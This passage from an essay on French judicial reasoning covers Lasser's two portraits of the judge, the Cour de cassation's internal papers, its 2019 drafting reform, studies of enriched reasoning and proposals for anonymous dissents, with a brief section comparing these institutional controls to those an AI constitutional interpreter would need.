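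In *Judicial (Self-)Portraits* (1995), Mitchel Lasser compares these papers with the published judgments and with law professors' notes on new cases. He concludes that French law maintains two portraits of its civil judge. In the official portrait, the judge applies the code almost like rules of grammar, and the code determines the answer once the facts are known. In the unofficial portrait, the judge weighs policy and looks for a solution that makes sense in today's society.

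The official portrait comes from legislation and the judgments, while the unofficial one comes largely from inside the court. *Anticipating Three Models of Judicial Control, Debate and Legitimacy* (Lasser, 2003), a summary of Lasser's then-forthcoming book, describes how reporting judges and advocates general write to their colleagues frankly and personally. They discuss earlier decisions, academic criticism, the need to update old law and, above all, what would be fair, but the judgment that follows mentions none of this.

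The internal papers contain much of I, the premises in the earlier scheme that lead from the text to the rule. French judges had these premises in writing but published the rule without them.

### The cyclist who could feel nothing

Lasser illustrates the gap with a judgment of 22 February 1995. A car hit Annick X while she was riding her bicycle and left her in a vegetative state. Her daughter sued the driver and his insurer. The court of appeal in Rouen refused compensation for Annick X's personal injury, because its expert had found that she could not feel pain, distress at her disfigurement or frustration at the pleasures she had lost. The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the decision and sent it to the court of appeal in Paris. Its judgment comes down to this:

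- **T**: whoever causes damage to another through his fault must repair it (article 1382 of the Civil Code)
- **R**: he must repair the damage in full, and a victim's vegetative state does not rule out any kind of compensation
- **Facts**: the court of appeal refused compensation for personal injury because the victim could feel nothing
- **Result**: the court of appeal violated article 1382

The judges state the first half of R at the top of the judgment, where readers expect the rule, but they put the second half, which decides the case, in a subordinate clause while explaining what the lower court had done wrong.

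The real dispute was about the word "damage". On a subjective view, pain and lost pleasure are losses only to someone who experiences them, so Annick X had no damage of this kind to repair. On an objective view, losing the capacity for a normal life is a loss whether or not the victim knows about it. Article 1382 does not define damage, and its words fit either view. The judges chose the objective view without mentioning the subjective one.

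The explanation came from Yves Chartier, whom the court's 2025 report quotes on the dangers of saying too much. In a note printed directly after the judgment in the law reports, he wrote that the judges had set aside the subjective view, which he called flawed though "logical". They had instead taken an ethical position that protects human dignity and vulnerable people, rejects any idea of "sub-humans", and allows for doubt about whether an unconscious person feels nothing. This position also brought the chamber into line with the criminal chamber. Chartier thought the crucial clause stood out more because it was extremely short.

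So an expert could easily find the interpretive step in this judgment, but testing it would be harder because Chartier's reasons do not all support the same rule. If the judges doubted the expert's finding, a better brain scan might justify a different result next time, but if they were protecting dignity, no scan would make any difference. A lower court with the next such patient would need to know which reason the judges relied on, and it could not learn that from the judgment.

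### What the papers are evidence of

This example pairs the judgment with a professor's note, which shows how a well-informed reader understood the ruling but doesn't prove what persuaded the judges. The court's internal papers are better evidence of that, but they have a similar weakness, since the people who write them are not the whole bench and the advocate general does not vote.

At France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, an officer called the *rapporteur public* gives an independent opinion on each case, much as an advocate general does. For *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant l'ouverture avancée des données judiciaires*, a report for a committee of the Assemblée nationale, Latombe (2025) asked the court how often its judges follow that opinion. The court answered that they reach the same general outcome in more than three quarters of cases, but that it could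 not say even roughly how often they do so for the same reasons. Anyone who read the officer's opinion as the judges' own reasoning would therefore usually be right about the result but might often be wrong about the reasons.

In *Questioning Judicial Deliberations*, a review of Lasser's finished book, Komárek (2009) also complains of "rather scant evidence" for some of its bold claims. He doubts that findings about the Cour de cassation hold for French courts in general, because lower courts deal with the facts of people's lives and argue differently.

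The papers do support the narrower conclusion that judges can debate fairness and policy at length and then publish a sentence that reads like a deduction from the code. The deductive form is therefore no evidence that the judges reached their decision by deduction. They may instead have started from the result they thought fair and looked for an article to cite, and the judgment would look the same.

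### Lasser's explanation

Lasser does not accuse French judges of bad faith. He explains their practice partly by a narrow French idea of "law" as something only the legislature makes. On this view, a judicial interpretation has authority but is not law, so judges are freer to change it when fairness or social change requires.

The rest of his explanation, and the main thesis of *Judicial Deliberations* (2004), is about how each system controls its judges. In France the control comes before and around the judgment:

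- **Selection and training.** In 2000 only about 8.5% of registered candidates passed the main entrance examination of the national school for judges. Those who get in spend about three years in classes and placements.
- **Hierarchy.** Judges make their whole career in one civil service, where their superiors review them regularly and promotion depends on those reviews.
- **A closed circle of advocates.** Only lawyers holding one of sixty state-recognised offices may plead before the court. About a hundred of them brought its cases when Lasser was writing, and it decided some 30,000 a year.
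- **Scholarly commentary.** A small group of professors, who have also come through national examinations, print their notes beside the judgments and so shape how other lawyers read them.

Lasser argues that these controls let the court keep its debates private, and that privacy makes the debates better. He cites American studies of laws that require public bodies to hold open meetings, and writes that truly open-ended discussion of fairness and policy rarely happens in public.

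American judges work outside any such career hierarchy, so in his account they have to justify their power in the opinion itself. Their opinions mix textual and policy arguments, and anyone can read both. The Court of Justice of the EU falls in between. It publishes a fairly terse judgment together with the advocate general's more argumentative opinion, and both rely on broad aims such as the effectiveness and uniformity of EU law. Komárek agrees with Lasser that this court too often uses those aims as slogans to cut the argument short.

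Lasser may well be right that French institutions produce careful and fairly predictable judges, but those institutions are less obviously good at catching departures from the text. Superiors can notice that a judge is slow, careless or eccentric, but they have no particular reason to object to a departure that the whole profession welcomes. Lasser counts the shared outlook of French judges and professors as a strength, and it does make individual judges less likely to depart from the text on their own. But they may also all miss the same departure, or see it and approve, as many public lawyers did in 1971.

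### Komárek's reply: watch the legislature

Komárek thinks Lasser has picked the wrong controls. He denies that the French still refuse to call judge-made rules law. According to one French textbook, most contemporary authors accept case law as a source of law. Komárek suspects this is exaggerated, but he finds the French debate about judicial lawmaking much like the debate elsewhere.

In his view, the court's legitimacy rests mainly on the legislature's power to respond to its rulings. Portalis, the main drafter of the Civil Code, expected judges to fill its gaps, but he also wanted the legislator to watch their case law and correct it. The French scholar Frédéric Zénati goes further, arguing that the founders meant the Cour de cassation to protect statutes from the other courts, as a "secular arm" of the enacted law, and never meant it to be an ordinary court. Its annual reports began as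 a way for the legislature to monitor the court, though the court later used them to announce its own innovations.

Lower courts provide another check, because the Cour de cassation's interpretations do not formally bind them. They can refuse to follow an interpretation and ask the court to reconsider it, as the judges in Lyon did before *Jand'heur*.

Parliament's response to the ruling that only a man and a woman could cohabit fits Komárek's account well. Members could see the result and disliked it, so they legislated without needing the judges' reasons.

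Legislative correction is a rather unreliable way to find departures, though. Parliament reacts only to results that enough voters or members dislike, so a popular departure gets no response. Members also have to hear about a ruling before they can correct it, which is less likely in a technical case. Komárek calls the vision of permanent control by the legislator "rather idealized". He is describing what makes the court's power acceptable to the French, and doesn't claim that Parliament catches most of the court's errors.

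It is also much harder for a legislature to override a court's reading of a constitution. Parliament can replace the Cour de cassation's reading of the Civil Code with an ordinary statute. After the 1971 decision, a government that wanted courts to check new associations in advance would have had to amend the Constitution or persuade the Conseil to change its mind.

Komárek makes a similar complaint about the American half of the thesis, arguing that US judges face institutional controls too. Politicians choose the federal judges, Congress can alter the jurisdiction of the federal courts, and scholars have found that the Supreme Court responds to majority opinion. If he is right, the contrast between French institutions and American argument is less sharp than Lasser makes it, and long opinions have never been the only control on US judges.

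### Is brevity a restraint?

French defenders of short judgments make three claims. A short judgment is precise, because judges who write little are less likely to lay down rules by accident. It helps keep the law uniform, because every court in the country can apply the same brief statement. It also stops the court from legislating.

According to Komárek, French lawyers attach some authority to everything the Cour de cassation writes, so by writing very little the court makes very few rules. The US Supreme Court, with its long opinions, produces far more statements that others can treat as law. Zénati adds that the Cour de cassation deliberately borrows the closed style of a statute, and that justifying its interpretation would weaken that interpretation.

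Zénati's argument is a good one about how many rules judges make, but brevity doesn't limit how far each rule lies from the text. The Conseil constitutionnel used four words to bring a whole catalogue of rights into its review. Another difficulty with the argument is that a court, unlike a legislature, has to derive its rules from an earlier text, and it hides that derivation if it writes in the style of a statute.

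In 1974 Adolphe Touffait and André Tunc published an article asking French courts, and the Cour de cassation in particular, to give more explicit reasons. Tunc was a leading comparative lawyer, and Touffait was the *procureur général* at the Cour de cassation, the head of its advocates general. Touffait's office was already writing down, case by case, the sort of considerations that the judgments left out. The court could therefore have said a good deal more without doing any new research, but it kept the old form for another forty-five years.

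Michel Troper's general theory of interpretation, which includes his remark that reasons can mask a judge's power, casts doubt on whether fuller reasons would have helped much. He argues that a legal text has no binding meaning until someone with authority gives it one, and that doing so is an act of will. A court whose decisions nobody can overturn is therefore free to choose its major premise, and a longer opinion may only hide that choice more persuasively.

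Lasser's papers fit part of this theory. Magistrates discussed among themselves several solutions the court could choose, but the court publicly presented one of them as what the code required.

In its strongest form, Troper's view would make it impossible for a ruling to depart from a text, because the text would have no meaning before judges interpreted it. But a ruling can still break the method the court claims to follow. If judges say they follow the drafters' intentions and then misreport the drafting debates, a reader can catch them, whether or not the text already had a fixed meaning. Judges who publish a single sentence commit themselves to very little that anyone could later hold against them. Troper's argument is therefore a good reason to check judges' stated reasons before trusting them, but a much weaker reason not to demand any.

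In *French and American Judicial Opinions*, Wells (1994) questions whether American opinions guide, persuade, confer legitimacy and constrain judges as Americans believe. He suspects that people who praise the form are thinking of the best opinions and forgetting the many ordinary ones. The same caution applies to *Blaisdell*, because its majority and dissent are far better argued than most opinions.

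### Who can read the papers now

When Lasser wrote his summary, the law reports printed very few of the internal papers each year, usually after heavy cuts. The first strong pressure for more openness came from the European Court of Human Rights, on behalf of the parties. In *Borgers v. Belgium* (1991), it held that the procedure of Belgium's supreme court, modelled on the French one, violated the right to a fair trial. It ruled against France's Cour de cassation in 1998 and against the Conseil d'État in 2001 because they had not given the parties proper access to the magistrates' arguments.

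The Conseil d'État conceded as little as it could, but the Cour de cassation, under its president Guy Canivet, opened its procedure to the parties and, to some extent, to the public. In *The European Pasteurization of French Law* (2005), Lasser says he thinks the new rights were of little practical use to litigants. He also fears that the reforms give French judges a more prominent public voice, and so more power, while weakening the old institutional controls before public argument is strong enough to replace them.

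According to Latombe, the reporting judge's work now has two parts. The first is an "objective" report, given to the parties and the advocate general, that sets out the facts, the legal questions, earlier cases and academic writing without proposing an answer. The second is a note giving the reporting judge's opinion and recommended solution, along with one or more draft judgments. Only the judges on the panel see the note and drafts, and the secrecy of deliberations covers both. The reporting judge's paper that Lasser described in 2003 included the recommendation, so the report that outsiders can now sometimes read is less revealing.

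The advocate general's opinion, which the parties can see, does recommend a result. But advocates general write opinions mainly in criminal appeals and in some important civil ones.

The court chooses which papers to put online, and only for decisions that it also selects for its official bulletin. Latombe gives the numbers:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Appeals to the Cour de cassation each year | over 20,000 |
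| Decisions printed in the bulletin each year | a little over 1,000 |
| Reports put online in 2021 | 43 |
| Reports put online in 2024 | 182 |
| Advocates general's opinions put online in 2021 | 57 |
| Advocates general's opinions put online in 2024 | 166 |

Publication has grown quickly, but in 2024 the court still put online fewer than one report for every hundred appeals. The court releases papers in cases it already considers important, which makes them less useful for finding departures. A departure in a case that seemed unimportant would probably leave no public papers.

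The court decides about half its cases without giving specific reasons, because it finds the appeal inadmissible or plainly hopeless. From 1986 it attached the appellant's arguments to its civil judgments, so readers could at least see what it had rejected. It stopped in March 2023, explaining that its reasoned judgments now reproduce those arguments, but this doesn't help readers of the unreasoned decisions.

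In January 2025 four members of the Assemblée nationale introduced *Proposition de loi visant l'ouverture avancée des données judiciaires* (Latombe, Martineau and colleagues, 2025), a bill they presented as a continuation of a recent national review of the justice system. The bill would put the Cour de cassation's reports and its advocates general's opinions online free of charge, along with the opinions of the *rapporteurs publics* in the administrative courts. Civil decisions without specific reasons would have to be published with the appellant's arguments. The reporting judge's private note and draft judgments would remain secret.

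The Assemblée's law committee adopted an amended version of the bill on 19 February 2025, with a debate planned for 6 March. The committee postponed the start date to 1 January 2028, so under its version the court keeps control over what it releases until then, even if the bill passes. The bill had not become law by late May, when legal scholars and judges met in Paris to discuss it at a round table announced in Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas' *L'open data des documents préparatoires aux décisions de justice* (2025).

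One member objected in committee that ordinary litigants do not know what a reporting judge is and would need years of legal study to follow the papers. She expected only judges, lawyers and law students to benefit. Another worried that the public would be confused when a *rapporteur public* recommended one result and the judges chose another. Such a disagreement is the most useful thing the papers could contain for anyone looking for departures, because it is the closest thing to a dissent in a court that has none.

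French law also bars anyone from reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour, and the bill would extend this rule to the reports and opinions. A scholar could then study how the court reasons, but could not lawfully compare a particular judge's recommendations over the years.

### The controls around an AI interpreter

An AI constitutional interpreter that wrote in the old French form would copy the court's short judgments without the institutional controls that Lasser and Komárek describe. Some of those controls have rough equivalents for an AI system, but others would exist only if its founders built them.

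| Control | Cour de cassation | AI interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | Public examinations and a national school | Developers train and test it, perhaps out of public view |
| Supervision | Superiors' reviews and promotion | No career, but its operator can retrain or replace it |
| Internal argument | Reporting judge and independent advocate general | Only if the founders add them |
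| Expert commentary | Professors' notes on new judgments | Possible if it publishes its rulings |
| Resistance from below | Lower courts can refuse to follow | Only if other bodies may refuse |
| Legislative answer | An ordinary statute | Usually a constitutional amendment |

Supervision is probably the hardest to carry over to an AI system. A French judge reaches the top court after colleagues have watched her work for decades, and she has a reputation to lose. An AI system's operator can retrain or replace it, which may be a stronger power than any French superior has. But if the operator is the government whose powers the constitution limits, this control could push the rulings away from the text.

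Commentary would also work less well, at least at first. Chartier could infer a great deal from one clause because he knew the earlier cases, the other chamber's position and the court's habits. Nobody would have that background for a new interpreter, and updating the model could make what people had learned about it outdated.

Without these supports, a short judgment still has some value in easy cases. If the interpreter's rule is written in the constitution, readers can confirm it, as they could in the New Caledonian case. In harder cases, a short judgment would show that the interpreter had chosen a rule but give critics almost no basis for testing that choice. French critics could turn to a professor's note or an advocate general's opinion, or wait for Parliament to act.

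The founders of an AI interpreter could, however, publish much more than French courts do. An AI system has no career that secrecy would protect, and probably no claim to the privacy that French law gives judges. The founders could require a report and an opposing opinion in every case and release both with the ruling, including the recommendations that French reporting judges share only with their colleagues. A French advocate general is a different person from the judges, but if the same model wrote both the ruling and the opposing opinion, the opinion would be much less useful because it might repeat the error it was supposed to find.

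## Before and after the 2019 French reform

The Cour de cassation has since changed the way it writes, so researchers can compare its old judgments with its new ones. The court still recruits its judges in the same way and applies largely the same codes. If readers catch departures better in one set of judgments than in the other, the institutions that Lasser described are therefore less likely to be the cause than they would be in a comparison between France and England.

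The judges made two changes at different times. Direct style, a format with ordinary sentences, numbered paragraphs and fixed headings, became the rule for all judgments on 1 October 2019. Enriched reasoning changes the content, and the judges use it only in selected cases, where they justify the rule itself as well as its application. A judgment in direct style can therefore still state its rule without justifying it.

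### How the reform came about

Touffait and Tunc's 1974 call for fuller reasons led to nothing for forty years. In September 2014 Bertrand Louvel, then first president of the Cour de cassation, began the work that led to the reform, and some chambers started to write fuller reasons before his commission had finished. The earliest judgment in the court's *Arrêts de motivation enrichie* (2018) is a criminal one from 18 November 2015, and ten more date from 2016. The commission reported in April 2017, and a second group under Bruno Pireyre made further recommendations in 2018.

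The new format followed in 2019. The Conseil constitutionnel had already stopped writing each decision as a single sentence in 2016, and the Conseil d'État was giving up the practice too. Deumier (2019), a law professor in Lyon, thought the change mattered as a symbol because the single sentence was what readers noticed first in a French judgment.

Enriched reasoning took longer to spread. The criminal chamber experimented with it from 2020 under its president, Christophe Soulard. In 2021 the "Cour de cassation 2030" commission on the court's future, chaired by the former Strasbourg judge André Potocki, recommended it for many more cases. Soulard, by then first president of the whole court, asked a working group to write a guide, which came out in September 2023. According to the Cour de cassation's 2025 report, most civil chambers had rarely written such reasons before this group started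 work in the autumn of 2022.

The reformers had several motives. Judges increasingly had to combine French statutes with EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court in Strasbourg could find their reasons too thin. A constitutional amendment of 2008 had also let litigants challenge statutes already in force. The reformers hoped that fuller explanations would restore some public confidence in judges. According to a paper published by AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts, the aim was to rest the court's legitimacy on "the authority of argument".

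### A new layout for the same syllogism

Hortala (2020), in *La réforme de la rédaction des décisions de la Cour de cassation*, examined the first judgments written in direct style. Each has three main parts, headed "Facts and procedure", "Examination of the grounds" and "For these reasons". The visa and the hat remain, and the court's drafting rules require judges to keep strictly to the syllogism. In a judgment of 16 January 2020, for example, paragraph 4 states the rule, paragraph 5 the minor premise and paragraph 6 the conclusion.

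To introduce the change, the court gave journalists a judgment of 28 November 2018 written in both formats. This is almost a controlled comparison, since the case and the result are the same. Hortala credits the new version with reproducing in full an argument by the appellant that the old one would have moved to an annex. That helps readers see what the court was answering, but it doesn't give them the court's own reasons for its rule.

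The headings address one of Weber's complaints, that even advocates mistook the appellant's argument for the court's answer. Hortala thinks this helps less experienced readers more than specialists, who gain little. She also finds the headings slightly less rigorous, because the one for the appellant's argument covers both the argument and the complaint it is meant to support. The old formula "then, according to the ground" kept the two separate.

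Numbering can also bring a hidden premise into view. On 13 January 2020 the plenary assembly, the court's most solemn bench, had to decide whether an outsider harmed by someone's breach of contract must prove a fault separate from the breach. Its reasoning takes four numbered paragraphs:

- **Paragraph 19**: under article 1382 of the Civil Code, whoever causes damage through his fault must repair it
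- **Paragraph 20**: a breach of contract can be an unlawful act towards an outsider whom it harms
- **Paragraph 21**: it is important not to obstruct compensation for this damage
- **Paragraph 22**: an outsider who shows that the breach caused the damage therefore need not prove a separate fault

Paragraph 19 is T and paragraph 22 is R. The premise in paragraph 21 is a policy choice of the kind judges used to keep in their internal papers. Hortala complains that giving it a separate paragraph cuts it off from the rest of the argument. But this isolation helps a critic, who can ask what in the code makes compensation matter more than the freedom of people who never made a contract with the victim, and can see that the judges gave no answer. She may also doubt paragraph 20, because article 1382 requires a fault and, without a further premise, breaking a promise is a fault only towards the person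 who received it.

Dividing a judgment into numbered paragraphs does not always help readers. Hortala found a criminal judgment in which one numbered paragraph contains only the words "In effect:", and another judgment that spreads the facts over twelve paragraphs. She also worries that the court will one day cite its earlier judgments by paragraph number, turning selected paragraphs into binding precedents, as in England. If that happened, readers would at least know which sentences the court regarded as its rule.

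Judges adopted the new format gradually, and many judgments given after the official date still used the old one. Hortala searched the public database for the new opening phrases and found them in 16% of judgments given between April 2019 and early July 2020 (1,374 of 8,606), and in 68% of those given in July 2020 (352 of 519). The judges were still using the old format to finish cases they had prepared before October 2019. Her search misses judgments that used the new format with a different opening, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

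### What enriched reasons may contain

The 2023 guide defines enriched reasoning as reasoning that includes things French judges traditionally left out and connects them into the "intermediate links" that justify the court's principle. These links are the premises that lead from the text to the rule, labelled I in the earlier scheme. The judges keep the three steps of the syllogism and extend the first.

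The Cour de cassation's report lists what the working group allows judges to include, and illustrates most of it with published judgments.

| What judges may include | Example | What a critic can check |
|---|---|---|
| Method of interpretation | A chamber read the words "where applicable" in a 2022 decree by their purpose | Whether the decree had that purpose |
| Drafting history | In 2023 the plenary assembly relied on the preparatory papers of the convention against torture | Whether the papers support the reading |
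| Precedents | The court cites its own judgments, mostly when it changes its position | Whether they decided what the court says |
| A rejected alternative | In 2020 a chamber wrote that one reading of a rule on jurisdiction seemed "difficult to accept" | Whether that reading fits the text better |
| Scholarship | In 2023 the plenary assembly referred to "part of" the scholarship | Very little, because the guide forbids naming authors or works |
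| The advocate general's opinion | Some commercial judgments refer to it | The opinion itself, if it is online |

The working group treats the method of interpretation as central, and illustrates it with a story told by Stephen Breyer, a former justice of the US Supreme Court. A biology teacher boards a train to Paris with twenty live snails in a basket. The ticket inspector demands a fare for each snail, because the rules require one for every animal carried in a basket. The teacher replies that the rules are about cats and dogs. An observer can judge the dispute only by knowing whether the inspector reads "animal" literally or by the purpose of the rule. Similarly, if a judgment doesn't state its method, critics have no agreed standard to apply to it.

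The guide recommends enriched reasons when the court overturns its own case law, when a party invokes a fundamental right, and when the judges refer a question to the Court of Justice of the EU or refuse to. It only suggests them for new questions of principle, cases likely to attract public attention, and very technical points on which the court wants to guide practitioners. It never requires them, so each bench is free to decide whether to give them. Matet (2024) notes that judges do so particularly when they want to mark a development.

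### A rule from 1971 and the judgment that gave it up

When the Cour de cassation quashes a decision, it usually sends the case to another court. On 30 April 1971 it held that if that court followed the quashing judgment, the losing party could not appeal again on the ground that the Cour de cassation had since changed its position in a different case. The plenary assembly confirmed this on 21 December 2006. A party could therefore lose permanently under a rule that the Cour de cassation had abandoned.

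Both of these judgments belong to the period of the single sentence. On 2 April 2021 the plenary assembly changed the rule, and this time it gave enriched reasons. According to the Cour de cassation's report, the judges cited the judgments of 1971 and 2006 and then explained where the old rule had come from:

- **T**: article L. 431-6 of the code of judicial organisation, which governs when a case goes to the plenary assembly
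- **I**: the article, read *a contrario* (inferring from what it provides for one situation that the opposite holds in others), together with the principles of good administration of justice and legal certainty
- **R until 2021**: a party cannot attack a decision that followed the quashing judgment, even if the court has since changed its position in another case
- **R from 2021**: a party can do so if the law has changed since the quashing judgment and an appeal is still open

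A critic can now look up the two precedents to see whether the court described them fairly. She can read article L. 431-6 and ask how a provision about which bench hears a case could bar an appeal. The judges gave that inference little weight, calling the old rule *prétorienne* (judge-made) and writing that it rested "essentially" on the two principles. She can also ask why legal certainty should no longer outweigh the losing party's interest, as it had for fifty years, and whether Parliament should have made that choice.

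Answering these questions did not require the judges' private notes. But the judges explained how weakly the text supported the old rule only when they were giving it up. They had a reason to be candid then, because the explanation helped justify the change. A reader who suspected a departure in 1971 or 2006 needed the same information at the time, from judges who had no such reason to provide it.

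A reversal of 20 January 2023, on the pension paid after an accident at work, gives critics a firmer point to check. The plenary assembly conceded that its previous case law was meant to avoid compensating victims twice for the same harm, but said it fitted poorly with the way the pension is calculated, from the victim's reference salary and degree of disability under article L. 434-2 of the social security code. Anyone can check that formula in the code. The judges added that some scholars had made the same criticism, but under the guide they could not name them, so a reader has to find those scholars or trust the court.

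### The Toulouse study

Sébastien Pellé, a law professor in Toulouse, led a group of academics who worked with the Cour de cassation for more than two years to study its new reasoning. The court's 2025 report summarises the book they published in October 2024. Specialists in twelve branches of private law read decisions from October 2019 to December 2023, with a few from before and after. They used "markers", such as a cited precedent or a reference to the legislature's intention, to identify decisions that broke with the traditional style.

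This first step produced 840 decisions. The specialists then sorted them by how well the judges had explained their reasoning. They classed a decision as "enriched" if its added material formed links in the argument, "developed" if the judges had merely added something, such as a bare citation, and "doubtful" otherwise. The summary reports 403 enriched decisions, about 48%, although its figures by branch add up to 405.

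| Branch of law | Decisions selected | Enriched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and procedure | 344 | 159 | 46% |
| Employment and social law | 147 | 95 | 65% |
| Civil procedure | 78 | 27 | 35% |
| Real estate and construction | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Property | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Seven other branches | 200 | 95 | 48% |

The 48% is a share of decisions the specialists had already chosen for their unusual reasoning, so it doesn't mean that the court now explains itself in half its cases. With more than 20,000 appeals a year, there was roughly one enriched decision for every two hundred appeals in the study's main period. The specialists did not cover every branch of law and may have missed some decisions, but the true share is very unlikely to be large.

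On form, they found that references to case law, usually the court's own judgments, were the most common marker in every branch. References to the legislature's intention were also among the main markers. Rejected alternatives, scholarship, the advocate general's opinion and arguments from consequences were less common. Judges therefore add material that connects a ruling to earlier rulings more often than material that would show why another reading of the text was wrong.

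Some judges who mention an alternative reading set out both readings and explain their choice. Others adopt a reading at the start and mention the opposing one only to make theirs look stronger. A critic learns much more from an alternative that the judges treated as a serious possibility.

The specialists concluded that a marker does not guarantee an argument. Some judges wrote that their interpretation followed from the parliamentary debates but did not quote or describe them. Others cited an earlier judgment without explaining its basis. The specialists refused to call these decisions enriched, because the judges were still relying on authority. They accepted as enriched a few decisions that contained no marker but set out every step of the reasoning.

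They also found that enriched reasons had become the norm for reversals of case law in every branch, but not for the other kinds of case on the guide's list. Judgments of equal importance could have traditional, developed or enriched reasons. The choice looked discretionary, and outsiders could rarely tell why a bench had made it. The specialists suggested that the court could follow a fully reasoned "pilot" judgment with shorter ones that cite it, so readers would at least know where to find the argument.

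### What counting citations can show

Ronan Pons worked on a much larger scale. In Les Petites Affiches (2026), a French law journal, he examined how the court's citation of precedents changed across nearly 110,000 decisions from 2017 to 2024. The period begins more than two years before the new format took effect, so he could compare decisions from before and after. Unlike the Toulouse group, he did not rely on specialists to pick out interesting judgments.

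A count of citations measures one part of the reform well, because the old form did not allow the court to cite itself. But precedents only show whether a ruling agrees with earlier rulings, which may themselves have departed from the text. Suppose a judgment today supports its rule by citing one from 1971. If the judges in 1971 interpreted the code in a single sentence and gave no reasons, the citation does not help a reader compare the rule with the code.

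The same difficulty affects the Toulouse finding about reversals. Judges now explain themselves most reliably when they depart from their own case law, which is not the same as departing from the text. A court will give enriched reasons when it corrects an old misreading and returns to the statute. But if it misreads a statute for the first time, it overturns nothing and may decide that the case needs no special explanation.

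Neither study can show whether readers catch more departures from the text than they did before 2019. The Toulouse specialists judged how well the court explained its rules, and did not set out to judge whether the rules were faithful to the texts. Pons's data are about citations. As with the famous rulings, measuring detection would require someone to judge independently which decisions from both periods departed from the text.

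Other changes during the same period would also make the reform's effects hard to isolate. While the judges were changing their style, the court was putting more of its reports and opinions online, and new sources of law were changing the questions it had to answer. If critics found more departures in 2023 than in 2018, any of these changes could be the cause. For direct style, researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing chambers at the end of 2019. According to Hortala's monthly figures, the criminal chamber was already writing dozens of judgments a month in the new format by then, while most of the civil chambers had hardly begun. However, the criminal chamber's cases differ from the others in many ways besides their format.

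### The limit set by caseload

The court cannot easily give enriched reasons in every case. Hortala counts 763 judgments in January 2020, about 35 for each working day. Enriched reasons usually come from a slower track for important cases. According to *Faut-il introduire l'opinion séparée à la Cour de cassation ?* (Martinel and Fouquet, 2025), the reporting judge on this track works from the start with an advocate general and a researcher, and sometimes with a second reporting judge. They discuss possible solutions at a preparatory meeting before the reporting judge files any papers.

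Louvel's commission had hoped to filter appeals, which would have given the judges more time for each case. Hortala writes that by 2020 the proposal seemed to have given way to plans for a stronger admission procedure and for treating cases differently according to their importance. The Toulouse specialists observed that rejections without specific reasons were increasing at the same time as enriched judgments, which explained a small number of decisions much better.

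This way of saving time is sensible for a court that mainly wants to settle the law, but risky if the aim is to find departures. The judges have to decide which cases deserve an explanation, and a case may look easy to them because they take a doubtful reading for granted. Outsiders cannot correct that choice, because the reasons that might have revealed the mistake were never written. Checking a random sample of the brief decisions would help if someone had time to reconstruct the missing arguments.

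### The proposal for an anonymous minority opinion

Even the best enriched judgment is the majority's own account of its reasoning. The 2030 commission therefore proposed in 2021 that judges who lost the vote should sometimes be able to include a short, anonymous opinion, moderate in tone, within the judgment. A standard sentence would introduce it as an analysis that the judges had debated but that had not won a majority. The commission meant this for cases where the minority position was solidly argued and no compromise was possible.

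Potocki later told the court's working group that complex decisions could no longer be presented as logically necessary and inevitably unanimous. The group heard judges, advocates and professors between March and December 2024. Those in favour of separate opinions expected the main benefit to come before publication, because a majority that knows its colleagues may publish an objection has to deal with it. Without separate opinions, it could leave out the difficulty and no one would read about it.

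The most serious legal objection comes from the secrecy of deliberations. Article 448 of the code of civil procedure makes judges' deliberations secret, and French courts take this to cover each judge's vote and personal opinion. A judge who reveals them risks criminal and disciplinary penalties, and the decision may be void. Secrecy protects judges from anyone who might threaten them before a vote or punish them after it. Some people the group heard thought that artificial intelligence made this protection more important because it makes individual judges easier to profile.

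Defenders reply that other countries manage to separate the discussion from the opinion. Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court told the group that everything his colleagues say and draft during deliberation stays confidential, but that each judge must then state a view publicly and give reasons for it. In Switzerland, by contrast, if the federal court's judges disagree and one of them asks for it, they argue and vote in front of the parties and the public. They do not publish dissents, so later critics have no written record of the minority's argument.

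A second objection is that separate opinions would weaken the authority of judgments by showing that only a majority supported the ruling and by giving the losing side ready-made arguments against it. In the Cour de cassation's report, the group replies that some people had the same fear about enriched reasoning, which the group believes has not weakened the court's most important judgments at all. It finds the objection stronger for ordinary cases that settle no new point of law, where a published disagreement might encourage the next court to defy the ruling.

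For those who want to expose departures, this second objection is an argument in favour, because they lack ready-made criticism from someone who has read the file. Martinel and Fouquet mention a recent case in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and expressly cited a national court dissent that supported the same conclusion. The case shows that outside reviewers use such opinions, though not that the dissent led the Strasbourg judges to find the violation.

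Other opponents of separate opinions fear that judges would cling to their own positions instead of seeking agreement. The available evidence against this is weak. A 2012 study for the European Parliament found that only seven of the 27 member states prohibited separate opinions altogether. It also reported that, in countries that had recently begun to allow them, specialists had so far seen no harm to cooperation between judges.

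### The three options of 2025

The working group's report of May 2025 sets out three possibilities.

| Option | What the public would see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Named opinion | The minority's argument and its authors | Conflicts directly with the secrecy of deliberations |
| Anonymous opinion | The minority's argument, without names or numbers | Probably needs a statute, and may still conflict with secrecy |
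| Opinion used only in deliberation | The judgment alone | Gives readers no minority text |

The group advises against named opinions. The Conseil constitutionnel protects the secrecy of deliberations because secrecy protects judges' independence. The group doubts that the Conseil would accept an exception that exposed individual judges, since readers could learn the argument without the judges' names.

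Anonymity removes much of that constitutional problem. But French law may also keep secret the mere fact that the judges disagreed, and the case law tends to support that reading. The group knew of no country that had adopted such a system, though it reported that the World Trade Organization uses one. The group drafted a possible statute with several precautions. Only the plenary assembly and mixed chambers (benches drawn from several chambers) could publish these opinions, because people might guess the author on a bench of three judges. The opinion would not reveal how many judges supported it, and it could contain only arguments that its authors had raised during deliberation. The majority could block it for breaking rules of form or tone, but not because they disagreed with it.

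These precautions would protect judges but make the opinions less useful to critics. Hortala counted 1,744 judgments in the new format up to July 2020, of which only three came from the plenary assembly and none from a mixed chamber, so anonymous opinions would be rare. They would also be optional, so that nobody could infer from the absence of an opinion that the vote was unanimous. Judges might never use the option. The rules of the German Federal Court of Justice have allowed judges to record a dissent in the court's private file since 1952, but according to the French report no judge has ever done so.

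Deumier suggested to the group that the court should first make better use of the discussion of rejected alternatives, which it already allows in enriched reasons. This fits French practice more easily and requires no change in the law. But the majority would still be writing the argument against its own decision and might leave out the strongest point. Readers would also not learn that the alternative had persuaded some of the judges. The group admits that the judges will sometimes not agree to include the alternative at all.

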